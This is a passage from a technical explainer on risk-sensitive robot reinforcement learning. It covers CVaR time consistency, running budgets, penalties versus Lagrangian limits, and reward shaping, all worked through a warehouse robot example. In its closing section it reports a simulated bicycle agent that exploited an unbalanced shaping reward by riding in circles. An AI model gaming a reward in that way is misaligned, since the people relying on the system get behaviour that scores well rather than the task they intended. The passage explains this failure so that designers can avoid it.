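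Many learning agents behave like this. In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent learns the whole distribution of its future total, not just the average, and a popular way to make it cautious is to pick the action with the best CVaR in the current state. Gagne and Dayan call this fixed CVaR, because the agent starts its assessment afresh in each state with the same α. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, cite a 2022 proof by Lim and Malik that such methods don't learn the best policy for the CVaR of the total. They also don't learn the best policy for the consistent alternative below.

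### Nesting one-step assessments

One remedy builds consistency into the risk metric. The robot starts from the last step and replaces that step's uncertain cost with its risk. It adds this number to the cost of the step before, takes the risk of the sum, and works back to the present:

risk now = ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + ρ(Z₃ + ...))),

where Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the costs of the steps and each ρ is a one-step metric such as CVaR. Ruszczyński developed this approach for step-by-step decision problems in 2010. Majumdar and Pavone report that the nested form is always time-consistent, and that under mild conditions every time-consistent metric has this form. In the coin example, each branch has a risk of 0, and the CVaR of a coin flip between 0 and 0 is 0, so the robot accepts the plan before the flip as well as after it.

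Planning stays simple. The lowest risk from state s is

V(s) = the minimum over actions of [cost of this step + CVaR of V(next state)],

which is the ordinary planning equation with CVaR in place of the average. The robot doesn't need to remember its past costs.

The drawback is that caution can compound. In the aisle example, the ordinary cost is 4, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision costing 200, and α = 0.05. Suppose the robot's model splits the collision risk into two steps. A worker is in the aisle with probability 0.05, and if so, the robot hits the worker with probability 0.02.

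1. If a worker is there, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 2% that are collisions and another 3% that are ordinary. The CVaR is (0.02 × 200 + 0.03 × 4) / 0.05 = 82.4.
2. If nobody is there, the cost is 4.
3. Before the robot knows, it faces 82.4 with probability 0.05 and 4 otherwise. The worst 5% are exactly the cases with a worker, so the nested risk is 82.4.

The distribution of the total cost hasn't changed, so its CVaR is still 7.92, but the robot would now accept a detour costing 80 to avoid the aisle. If the model had a third step, with a 0.05 probability that a worker is there, a 0.05 probability that the sensor misses them, and a 0.4 probability that a collision follows, the nested risk would be 200, the worst case. The nested opponent can multiply a probability by up to 20 at each step, so two steps allow a factor of 400. A programmer who adds detail to the model can therefore make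 the robot more cautious unintentionally.

Gagne and Dayan extend their example to show how cautious nested CVaR can become. From B, either action has a 10% chance of leading to D. From D there is a 10% chance of reaching E, and from E a 10% chance of losing 5. From the start, going right therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss. Nested CVaR at α = 0.1 carries the −5 back to the start, so the agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid it, while the CVaR of the total return for going right is about 0.6.

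Nesting doesn't always add caution, though. In the coin example, the nested risk is 0 and the CVaR of the total is 4.5.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested metrics for decisions made over time, but they concede that these are hard to interpret. An owner would struggle to say how they feel about the worst 5% of the worst 5%. A designer can still choose the one-step α to match an answer the owner has given. In the two-step aisle, a one-step α of √0.05, or about 0.22, gives the opponent a total factor of 20 and a nested risk of 7.92. This calibration holds only for the number of steps in the model, so the designer has to repeat it whenever the model or the step length changes.

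### Committing to the objective at the start

The alternative is to keep the CVaR of the total cost, as seen from the start, and make the robot stick to the plan that minimises it. The threshold formula from the previous section shows what the robot has to remember:

CVaR = the minimum over b of [ b + (1/α) × the average of max(Z − b, 0) ],

where Z is the total cost. The designer wants the policy with the lowest CVaR, which means minimising over policies as well as over b. The order of two minimisations doesn't matter, so the designer can fix b first. Then b and 1/α are constants, and the policy only has to minimise the average of max(Z − b, 0). This is an ordinary expected cost. The robot pays nothing along the way, and at the end it pays the amount by which its total exceeds b. The payment is called a hinge cost because its graph is flat up to b and then rises in a straight line.

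The hinge cost depends on the total cost, so the robot's state has to include its remaining budget, which is b minus the costs so far.

1. Add the remaining budget to the state.
2. Solve the ordinary planning problem with the hinge cost at the end. This gives the lowest average excess for every starting budget.
3. Divide each average excess by α, add the starting budget, and choose the budget with the lowest result.
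4. Run the policy from that budget, subtract each cost as it arises, and never reset the budget during the run.

Bäuerle and Ott worked out this method for CVaR in 2011. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues trace a similar running total back to a 1977 paper by Kreps.

A small problem from Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, illustrates the method. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1.5 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. With α = 0.25, the goal is to maximize the average total reward over the worst quarter of runs. For rewards, b is a target instead of a budget, and the agent is penalized for falling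 short of it. The table applies the formula to five targets.

| Target b | After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 1 | Average shortfall | b − shortfall / 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Safe | Either | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | Gamble | Either | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| 1 | Gamble | Either | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Gamble | Safe | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Gamble | Gamble | 0.5625 | −0.25 |

The best target is 1.5. With it, the agent gambles if its first reward was 0 and plays safe if it was 1, which gives a CVaR of 0.75. An agent that always takes the same option, whatever its first reward, gets only 0.5. The last column dips between targets of 0.5 and 1.5, so a search that starts at 0.5 and moves only when the score improves will stay at 0.5. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a fine grid of target values.

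If an agent reassessed its risk after a first reward of 0, it would find that the worst quarter of the gamble's outcomes give nothing, and it would take the safe 0.5. To reach 0.75, it has to stick to the plan it made at the start.

This method also shapes the cost, by applying a curve to the total. The owner's α sets the slope and the calculation determines where the curve bends, so the curve isn't tuned by trial and error. The method doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's proof about per-step rewards, because its state includes the remaining budget.

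With the hinge, once the robot is certain to finish at or over budget, every further unit of cost adds the same amount to its score, so it ranks its remaining options by average cost alone. In the mission of 100 aisle crossings, the threshold was 596. A robot that collides on its first crossing has already spent 200, and the other 99 will cost at least 396, so its total will be at least 596. From then on it is risk-neutral, taking no more care to avoid a second collision than a robot that minimises expected cost. In Gagne and Dayan's gridworld, the committed agent similarly keeps heading for its goal along the edge of a lava pit, though it would have turned back if it had started there with the same α.

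### Other risk metrics and their guarantees

Wang and colleagues extend the method to a family of metrics called optimized certainty equivalents. For costs, such a metric is

the minimum over b of [ b + the average of ℓ(Z − b) ],

where ℓ is a curve that the designer chooses. One reading is that the owner sets aside b in advance and ℓ measures how bad it is to be wrong by a given amount.

| Curve ℓ(t) | Resulting metric |
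|---|---|
| t | Expected cost |
| max(t, 0) / α | CVaR |
| (e^(βt) − 1) / β | Entropic risk |
| t + λt² | Average plus λ times the variance |

Wang and colleagues prove that, with the budget added to the state, there is a starting budget for which the best risk-neutral policy does as well as any policy that remembers the whole run. So ordinary reinforcement learning can optimise any metric in the family. The budget follows a known rule, so adding it gives the agent nothing more to learn about its environment.

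The reduction doesn't repair a bad metric, so an agent that uses the variance curve still gains by wasting money after good luck.

Wang and colleagues also bound how much the agent loses while it learns. If an ordinary algorithm that explores efficiently has a guaranteed limit on its total loss over many rounds, the risk-averse version has the same limit multiplied by the size of the curve, which is 1/α for CVaR. The average loss per round typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. At α = 0.05 the multiplier is 20, so the general bound requires 400 times as many rounds to give the same assurance. Wang and colleagues derive a sharper bound for CVaR, but data about the tail is scarce by definition. Their separate guarantee for policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small adjustments, assumes that the total reward can take only a limited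 number of values.

Wang and colleagues tested two algorithms on the small problem above, with ten repeats each. For CVaR at 0.25, the exploring algorithm averaged 0.75 and the policy-gradient algorithm 0.71, compared with 0.5 for the best policy without a memory. For the average minus twice the variance, the scores were 0.81 and 0.75, compared with 0.5. Memory made no difference for the entropic risk, as expected for an exponential. With neural networks, training tended to stall at a policy without memory after about 2,000 steps and to reach 0.75 after about 8,000, so a designer who stopped early could wrongly conclude that the running total doesn't help. The problem has only two states, and they leave robotics to future work.

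### Learning before the bill arrives

The robot receives the hinge cost only at the end of a run, so if runs have no fixed end, it never gets that feedback. Muni and colleagues show that the only solution to Bäuerle and Ott's planning equation among bounded functions, where practical software usually searches, is 0 everywhere, which gives the robot no guidance.

One fix is to charge each step for how much it increases the total cost's excess over the budget. With a budget of 10 and four steps costing 4 each, the charges are 0, 0, 2 and 4. They add up to 6, the same as the hinge cost at the end, so the best policy doesn't change. The correct solution is then the only solution to the planning equation.

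If costs are discounted by 0.99 per step, the robot must also divide its remaining budget by 0.99 after every step to keep it in the same units as current costs. An unspent budget of 1 grows to about 20 by step 300. Code that subtracts the costs without this division will optimise a different objective.

Muni and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that crosses rough terrain. Each step costs 1, a crater costs 10, and the robot sometimes slips sideways. They stored the budget on a grid of 5,000 values and ran the learning algorithm ten times. A single training run produced policies for every α. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and somewhere between α = 0.6 and α = 0.5 it switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. At low α, the robot had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral robot.

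Rounding the budget to a grid introduces an error in the CVaR, which Muni and colleagues bound at 1,980 times the grid spacing for a discount of 0.99 and α = 0.05. This is a worst case, and the error vanished in their tests as the grid became finer, but the bound is still a good reason to repeat the calculation on a finer grid before trusting the result. Their experiments store values in a table, so they don't show how the method works with a camera or a laser scanner.

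Ávila Pires and colleagues keep the whole distribution of future rewards for each combination of state and "stock", their term for the running total of rewards. This lets their planner handle objectives beyond CVaR, such as finishing as close as possible to a target. Changing the starting stock changes the agent's goal, and in the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various specified scores this way. For CVaR, they prove that a grid search over the starting stock can come as close to the best result as the designer likes, but the designer has to work out the grid's range for each problem.

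They also found an objective for which the method fails. Suppose an agent maximises the probability that its discounted total is above 0. At each step it can take a reward of 1 and stop, or take nothing and wait. Waiting once more never lowers the probability, because the agent can still take the reward later, so it may wait forever and get nothing. This happens because the objective jumps at 0. CVaR avoids the problem because the hinge has no jump.

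Another approach adjusts α along the way instead of keeping a running total. In Gagne and Dayan's first example, raising α from 0.1 to 1 on arrival at B makes the agent gamble as planned. But the right adjustment depends on the plan, which the agent is still choosing. Muni and colleagues cite *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) among the work showing that planners built on this idea can miss the best policy. Gagne and Dayan used such a planner for the committed agent in their gridworld, so that agent's policy may not be exactly optimal.

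### Robots trained on tail objectives

NAVER LABS's *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021) describes a wheeled robot that learned to follow waypoints while avoiding obstacles. Its policy takes the level of caution as an input, so an operator can change that level without retraining. On a 107-metre course through a cluttered office, a risk-neutral robot collided five times, while each risk-averse one collided once or not at all.

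The experiment covered only one course, and the risk-averse robots also learned differently, by predicting the whole distribution of rewards. NAVER LABS notes that this often improves performance even for risk-neutral agents, so caution may not explain the whole difference. One robot trained at α = 0.25 was so cautious that it wavered from side to side near obstacles. In simulation, every robot averaged more than 0.15 collisions per run, which NAVER LABS attributes partly to sparse, cheap sensors.

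This robot's policy takes in its range readings, current waypoint, velocity and level of caution, but not a running total of cost. The robot therefore reassesses its risk as it goes, much like Gagne and Dayan's fixed CVaR. NAVER LABS lists time inconsistency among its unresolved questions. It also didn't compare the robots by CVaR, the objective some of them were trained to optimise.

Some newer systems do store the total. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) adds the accumulated cost to the robot's state, because otherwise the CVaR estimator can't distinguish a robot that has already had a bad run from one that hasn't. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the running total and the hinge with rewards learned from people's judgements, which works because the method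 only requires rewards that can be added up.

*DiffCVaR* (2026) argues that a fixed CVaR level α makes a robot too cautious in dense crowds, and trains the robot to vary it. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, criticise the common practice of training with one set of CVaR levels and then adjusting the level by hand or from sensor signals when the robot is in use. Their robot trains on many risk preferences and then follows a policy that allows for the worst of them. Changing α during a run may produce better driving, but the robot is then no longer minimising the CVaR of its total cost at any single α, so a reviewer would have to judge the robot by its results.

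Success on a simulated test doesn't show that the robot handled risk consistently over time. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) tests agents that can take a short path through a hazardous region or a longer way around it. Several methods never entered the hazard, so counting violations couldn't rank them, and *RS-Diffuser* compared them by average reward and by performance in the worst tenth of runs. An agent can pass this test without remembering its past costs.

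### Which remedy to use

A designer can often choose by asking the owner whether a robot that has a collision early in a run should be as careful as before for the rest of the run.

If the answer is yes, nesting is the better choice. It suits harm to people, which doesn't average out over many trips. When crossings are independent, their nested risks add up, so the robot stays out of the aisle however long the mission is. If it used the CVaR of the total instead, it would enter the aisle on a mission of 100 crossings. Nesting also suits a robot that runs indefinitely, since there is no obvious point to start or close a budget.

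A running total is better when costs add up against a limited resource, such as a repair fund or a battery, and the run has a clear beginning and end. The owner can then understand the objective, and the designer can check it by simulating many runs and averaging the costs of the worst ones. Muni and colleagues favour a running total for this reason. So do Wang and colleagues, although they say the choice is ultimately the user's.

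Gagne and Dayan fitted CVaR models to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage game and found signs of strong risk aversion in many of them. But the game was too simple to show whether people reassess their risk, commit to a plan or nest their assessments.

The software has to implement whichever remedy the designer chooses. Many robots recompute their plan several times a second. If each new plan minimises the CVaR of the remaining cost with the original α, the robot has neither remedy, even if its documentation describes one. A reviewer can check this by stopping a robot halfway through a run and restarting it. A robot with a running total should recover its remaining budget from storage, and a robot with a nested metric should continue as it would have without the interruption.

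An owner who accepts an exponential curve doesn't have to choose between the entropic risk of the total and the nested entropic risk. The two are equal because averaging exponentials in stages gives the same result as averaging them all at once. The average and the worst case are also consistent over time, so Gagne and Dayan's versions of CVaR agree when α is 1, where CVaR is the average, and as α approaches 0, where it approaches the worst case.

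## Choosing between a penalty and a limit on bad events

Nearly every objective so far combines delays and collisions in one score, so a large enough reduction in delay can outweigh some chance of a collision. An owner may prefer to limit how often collisions happen and ask for the best-scoring behaviour within that limit. The designer can write the limit into the problem directly or look for a penalty that makes the robot respect it, and the two approaches often lead to different behaviour.

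### Limits on probability and on expected harm

A chance constraint caps the probability of a bad event. The warehouse owner might allow a collision on at most 1 trip in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005. A constrained Markov decision process caps an expected amount instead. Each step has its ordinary cost and a second cost, which might count collisions or measure injury. If C is the total of the first and D the total of the second, the designer looks for the policy that

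minimises E[C] subject to E[D] ≤ d.

If a trip can have at most one collision, the expected number of collisions equals the probability of one, so limiting either has the same effect. Over a mission of 100 aisle crossings, the expected number is 0.1 and the probability of at least one is 0.095. Expected numbers are easier to plan with because they add up step by step. To cap the probability of at least one collision, the designer has to record in the robot's state whether it has already had one, or end the run at the first collision. Wang and Chapman formulate the general problem so that it can limit any summary of any cost, such as the highest water level in a reservoir.

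With a limit of 0.0005, the warehouse robot can't always take the aisle, where it collides once in 1,000 trips. But it can take the aisle on some trips. If it does so with probability θ, its chance of a collision is 0.001 × θ and its expected cost is

θ × 4.196 + (1 − θ) × 7 = 7 − 2.804 × θ.

The cost falls as θ rises, so the best policy has the largest θ the limit allows, 0.5. The robot takes the aisle half the time, at an expected cost of 5.598.

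### Why no fixed penalty produces the mixture

Suppose the designer drops the limit and instead adds an extra penalty λ to the 200 that a collision already costs.

| Extra penalty λ | Score of the aisle | Score of the corridor | What the robot does | Collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.196 | 7 | Always takes the aisle | 0.001 |
| 2,000 | 6.196 | 7 | Always takes the aisle | 0.001 |
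| 2,804 | 7 | 7 | Indifferent | Anything from 0 to 0.001 |
| 4,000 | 8.196 | 7 | Never takes the aisle | 0 |

A policy that takes the aisle with probability θ scores 7 − θ × (2.804 − 0.001 × λ). This is a straight line in θ, so unless the line is flat, its lowest point is at θ = 0 or θ = 1. When λ is exactly 2,804, the line is flat and every θ scores 7. The mixture then has the same score as always taking the aisle, which breaks the limit, so the penalty doesn't favor the mixture.

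Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give a similar example, in which a robot can either stay put and earn nothing or collect a reward of 1 and then fail. Their limit allows it to take the reward with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of 10 makes that policy optimal, and at 10 every other probability of taking the reward is equally good. The theory of constrained problems guarantees a penalty at which some optimal policy also solves the problem with the limit. But Massiani and colleagues point out that the other optimal policies at that penalty can be unsafe or needlessly cautious, and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to problems that allow some risk.

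A more complex per-step reward wouldn't help. Skalse and Abate rank policies as an owner with a limit would. Any policy that respects the limit ranks above any that breaks it. Cheaper policies rank higher among those that respect the limit, and less harmful ones rank higher among those that break it. They prove that if one per-step reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can too. In the warehouse, the owner's ranking improves as θ goes from 0 to 0.5 and worsens after that. No weighted sum can match this, because a weighted sum is linear in θ and so cannot rise and then fall.

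The only exceptions are trivial cases where every policy meets the limit, no policy does better than just reaching it, or the two rewards rank policies identically. Unlike their theorem about curves, this one has no condition on the discount and applies within a single environment. Their result that a suitable reward can make any one policy optimal doesn't help, because it covers only policies that take a fixed action in each state, and the mixture doesn't.

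### Flipping a coin over safety

Flipping the coin meets the owner's limit if the limit is on the average number of collisions. Over 2,000 trips the robot has one collision on average, and it saves 2,804 compared with always taking the corridor. Taking the aisle on every second trip would have the same effect without randomness.

The coin makes the robot enter the aisle less often, but whenever it does enter, its chance of a collision is still 0.001, twice the limit. If the owner meant that no trip should carry more than a 0.0005 chance of a collision, the robot has to take the corridor every time. The owner therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to each trip or to the average over many trips. An average limit also lets the robot concentrate its risk in one place, so that one group of workers faces nearly all of it.

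Flipping a coin also ignores information about which trips are safer. Suppose half the trips are at night, when the chance of a collision in the aisle is 0.0002, and half are by day, when it is 0.0018. The average is still 0.001. A robot that takes the aisle only at night has an expected cost of 5.52, slightly less than the coin's 5.598. It also has a fifth as many collisions as the coin, and its chance of a collision stays within the limit on every trip. Before accepting a random policy, a designer should look for something the robot could observe that distinguishes safer trips from riskier ones.

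Driving slowly through the aisle might also avoid the coin. Suppose it has an expected cost of 6 and a collision chance of 0.0004. It then meets the limit on every trip and costs 1 less than the corridor, so an owner who dislikes the coin would probably choose it. But no fixed penalty would make the robot choose the slow aisle. With the penalty included, the fast aisle has a lower total cost when the penalty is below 2,804, and the corridor does when it is above 2,804. At exactly 2,804, the slow aisle's total is 7.12 and the other two are at 7.

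Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove the same thing for a smooth problem in *Position*, which argues against fixed penalties in deep learning. They minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with a limit ε on sin x. The right answer is the x at which sin x equals ε. If a penalty on sin x replaces the limit, a coefficient below 1 gives π/2, which breaks the limit, and a coefficient above 1 gives 0, which goes far beyond what the limit requires. No coefficient gives a solution between the two.

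### Adjusting the penalty during training

Lagrange's method attaches a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to any excess over the limit. The score of a policy becomes

E[C] + λ × (E[D] − d).

The limit can be treated as a game in which an opponent sees the policy, then picks any λ of at least 0 to make its score as high as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can raise the score without bound by increasing λ. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the ordinary cost. The policy with the lowest score against this opponent is therefore the one with the lowest ordinary cost within the limit.

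In the warehouse the opponent's best multiplier is 2,804, and the score there is 7 − 2,804 × 0.0005 = 5.598, which equals the cost of the mixture. The multiplier is also the rate at which the cost falls as the limit is loosened, so allowing another 0.0001 collisions per trip would save 0.28 per trip. The limit therefore implies that avoiding a collision is worth 2,804 on top of the 200 it already costs, and the owner can check whether that seems right.

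Earlier, the same 1 in 2,000 was the collision risk at which the owner was indifferent between the aisle and the corridor. That indifference point implies a total collision cost of 6,004, so a robot whose aisle has a risk of 1 in 1,000 should never enter it. If the designer instead uses 1 in 2,000 as a limit on the average risk, the implied total is only 3,004 and the robot takes the aisle on half its trips.

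Nobody knows the right λ in advance for a complicated robot, so the training program adjusts it:

new λ = the larger of 0 and [λ + η × (measured harm − d)],

where η sets the size of the adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation, which rises when harm is above the budget and can fall when the policy is safe.

Suppose η is 100,000 and λ starts at 0. While the robot takes the aisle, its harm is 0.0005 over the limit, so λ rises by 50 at each update. After 57 updates, λ is 2,850 and the robot switches to the corridor. Its harm is now 0.0005 under the limit, so λ falls to 2,800, the robot returns to the aisle, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over this cycle, its harm equals the limit. But the designer deploys only the last policy, which always takes the same route, either the aisle or the corridor, depending on when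 training stopped. To meet the limit on average, the designer could save both policies and pick one at random for each trip.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) studied such oscillations in learning agents, where they cause violations during training. The standard rule adds up past violations, so it responds late and overshoots. The paper added one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast harm is changing, as in controllers that hold a motor at a set speed. It reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and the standard rule, even after a lot of tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) has the controller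 estimate and cancel disturbances. It treats both earlier rules as special cases, but its tests are all in simulation.

Rare events cause another problem that better control of the multiplier can't fix. Suppose the program measures harm over 1,000 trips before each update. Even if the robot always takes the aisle, it has no collisions in 37% of these batches. After each of those batches, the program lowers the multiplier even though the robot is breaking the limit.

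### When a fixed penalty is enough

The difficulties with fixed penalties arise when the limit allows some risk. If the limit is zero and the robot can always meet it, a large enough penalty works. In the warehouse, any extra penalty above 2,804 makes the robot take the corridor, which is the lowest-cost policy with no collisions.

Massiani and colleagues prove this for a wide class of problems. They define the viability kernel as the set of states from which the robot can avoid failure for ever. A car heading for a wall may be outside it long before the impact, because it can no longer stop. They prove that there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy stays inside the kernel and is the best of those that do. The threshold is roughly

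(the most the robot can earn once failure is inevitable − the least it can earn by staying safe) / γ^T,

where γ is the discount and T is the longest time that failure can take. A larger penalty is equally good in theory, since a robot that never fails never pays it.

Dividing by γ^T makes the required penalty grow quickly with the delay before failure. In one example, a robot on a shelf has a badly designed reward that gives it −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but +1 per unit of time while it falls off the edge. With the example's settings, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time, 39 if it lasts 3, and 295 if it lasts 5. The suggested remedy is to penalise the earlier of two linked states when failure is already inevitable in both, which here means penalising the step off the edge.

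The threshold also depends on the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite was rewarded only for reaching its target orbit and staying there, any positive penalty was enough. When it received a reward of 1 for being near the target height, whatever its speed, the threshold was 111. When it lost reward for speed and thrust instead, the threshold was 136. A penalty much larger than the reward can therefore still be too small, and adding helpful rewards later may make a sufficient penalty insufficient.

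The proof assumes that the effects of the robot's actions are deterministic, that failure comes within a bounded time once it is inevitable, and that the robot finds the exact optimum. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to uncertain effects if the robot can avoid failure whatever happens. If it can't, they expect penalties to make the robot's behaviour worse. They leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for a neural network, which only approximates the optimum.

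Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow uncertain effects but require every unsafe state to end the run. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest possible chance of ending in an unsafe state, even if that chance isn't zero. Their formula for the reward at unsafe states, which they call the Minmax penalty, is the lower of R_min and

(R_min − R_max) × D / C.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step, and D is the longest expected run under any policy. C is the smallest difference that switching policies can make to the chance of a safe ending, so it measures how much the agent's choices affect safety.

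Suppose each minute in the warehouse costs between 0 and 1, and the two routes take 4 and 7 minutes. Then D is 7 and C is 0.001, so the formula gives a penalty of 7,000. That is exactly right if minutes in the aisle cost 0 and minutes in the corridor cost 1. If every minute costs 1, about 3,000 is enough. *ROSARL* also claims in its theorem that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. This is too strong, since 3,500 would keep the robot in the corridor when every minute costs 1. If the building had two equally safe corridors, switching between them would not affect safety, so C would be 0 and the formula would give no finite penalty.

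Nangue Tasse and colleagues don't calculate D and C in practice. Their algorithm assumes that C is 1 and sets the penalty from the range of the agent's value estimates, which widens as the agent learns. In the warehouse, the penalty would start near 7, far below what is needed. They say the agent still raises its penalty slowly each time it accidentally enters an unsafe state. It therefore has to have accidents before the penalty is high enough.

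They tested the method in a small grid with lava, where the agent sometimes slipped, and the learned penalty grew as slipping became more likely. In a harder version of a Safety Gym task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal, and any collision ended the episode. Two algorithms with the collision limit set to zero still failed fairly often over ten training runs. Agents trained with the learned penalty failed much less often but earned somewhat lower rewards. This is evidence for using penalties in tasks where a collision ends the episode, but the method covers only such tasks. It makes no distinction between breaking a vase and hitting a baby, in their example, and they describe the resulting policies as very risk-averse.

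### Recent comparisons

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalties with multipliers on a classification task, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, and 15 reached the target. The classifier trained with a multiplier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the one trained with the penalty that came closest to the target.

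A finer search might have found a coefficient that worked, somewhere between 1 and 2.15, but each attempt takes a full training run. On a second task, a bisection search needed seven runs to find a coefficient that made half of a network's parameters zero. Adjusting a multiplier instead added about 5% to the training time on the first task and under 2% on the second.

These are ordinary deep-learning tasks, in which the program can accurately measure the quantity being limited at every step. A robot's collision rate is much harder to measure. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) mapped the trade-off between reward and safety cost on eight reinforcement-learning tasks and found that it was highly sensitive to the multiplier.

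A penalty weight that is tolerable on one task can be too large for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks and recorded which ones kept at least 75% of the reward earned with no penalty. The largest was 1 in a simple grid, 10 for a car and a running robot, and 30 for a point robot and a four-legged one.

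Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make designers more accountable, which bears directly on cost function hacking. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the safety requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas changing a limit from 0.0005 to 0.001 visibly changes the requirement, and a reviewer can measure whether the robot meets it. They acknowledge that a model can satisfy a limit on its training data and break it in use, and that multipliers can oscillate or diverge. They reply that penalties have the first problem too, and that using a penalty only moves the second into the choice of coefficient.

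### How each choice fails

If the penalty is too small, an agent can lower its total cost by entering an unsafe state. In *ROSARL*'s simplest example, the goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and every step costs 1. If entering the unsafe state also costs only 1, the lowest-cost policy is to enter it, because that ends the run sooner.

A penalty that is too large stops the robot from making any deliveries. In the crowded building described earlier, where every trip has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collision, the robot stays in its depot if the extra penalty is above 1,404. But keeping it out of the warehouse aisle takes an extra penalty of more than 2,804, so no single penalty can give an owner both deliveries in the crowded building and no collisions in the warehouse.

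Freezing can also come from training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties for the lava made the agent take longer to learn, even when the final policy was good. A limit of zero can have a similar effect, because measured harm is never below zero and so the multiplier can never fall. Crashes early in training raise the multiplier, and it stays high after the robot has learned to drive. As before, a designer can use the break-even crash rate to tell whether the objective or the training is at fault.

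A limit can also make a robot freeze. With a limit of 0.0005 in the crowded building, the robot can deliver only 1 parcel in 20, at an expected cost of 19.30. If it had to deliver every parcel, no policy would meet the limit and the multiplier would grow forever. Ramirez and colleagues regard this growth as a useful warning, since it often means that the limit is impossible to meet. There is no such warning when a penalty makes the robot freeze.

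A limit on the probability of a violation ignores how bad the violation is. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (2016), in *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations*, study planners that maximise the probability of keeping the total cost under a threshold, such as an electric car's battery charge. They note that such a planner treats every overrun alike, a weakness it shares with VaR. Minimising expected cost under a probability limit gives some protection, because a very large overrun still raises the average.

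Limiting the expected amount of harm takes severity into account but can still allow rare disasters. *Saute RL* measured safety costs during training on a task where a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards. The method with the extra control terms had a lower average cost per run than the standard multiplier (13.7 versus 16.7), but its cost on the worst 1% of runs was higher, exceeding 83 compared with 64. A version that limited CVaR averaged 1.0 and exceeded 39 on the worst 1%. *Saute RL* proposes adding the remaining safety budget to the state. This method averaged 0.2, had no safety cost on at least 99% of runs, and scored only slightly worse on the task. These figures come from one task, and nobody has shown that they would hold for a real car.

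### A rule for choosing

Ramirez and colleagues recommend using penalties to express preferences and limits to enforce requirements. A designer can apply this advice in four steps to a robot that may cause harm.

1. Ask whether the owner would accept more of the bad events for a large enough saving. If so, use a penalty and calculate it from the owner's indifference point. Recalculate when the robot moves to a place where the stakes or the alternatives differ.
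2. If the owner wouldn't, check whether the robot can avoid the event entirely from every state it may start in. If it can, block the actions that lead to the event. Where that isn't practical, use a penalty above the threshold and check that the robot still does its job.
3. If some risk is unavoidable, set a limit, and write down whether it applies to each trip or to an average, and over what period. Cap the probability if all the events are about equally bad, the expected harm if they vary, and the CVaR of the harm if the owner fears a rare disaster most.
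4. Train with an adjustable multiplier, then measure the harm caused by the policy that will actually run. Tell the owner the final price and whether the robot chooses at random. If the price keeps rising, ask the owner to relax the limit or accept a robot that mostly stays in its depot.

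## Speeding up learning without changing the objective

Even with the right penalty or limit, a robot may never learn its job, because an untrained robot may wander for thousands of runs without delivering anything. The usual remedy is to add hints, which are shaping terms meant only to speed up learning, such as a reward for getting closer to the destination or a penalty for drifting out of a lane. Many hints also change which policy is best, but one kind provably doesn't.

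### How hints change the best policy

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. The program was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not equally penalized for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Each circle earned it more reward, because the bicycle was heading towards the goal for half of the circle.

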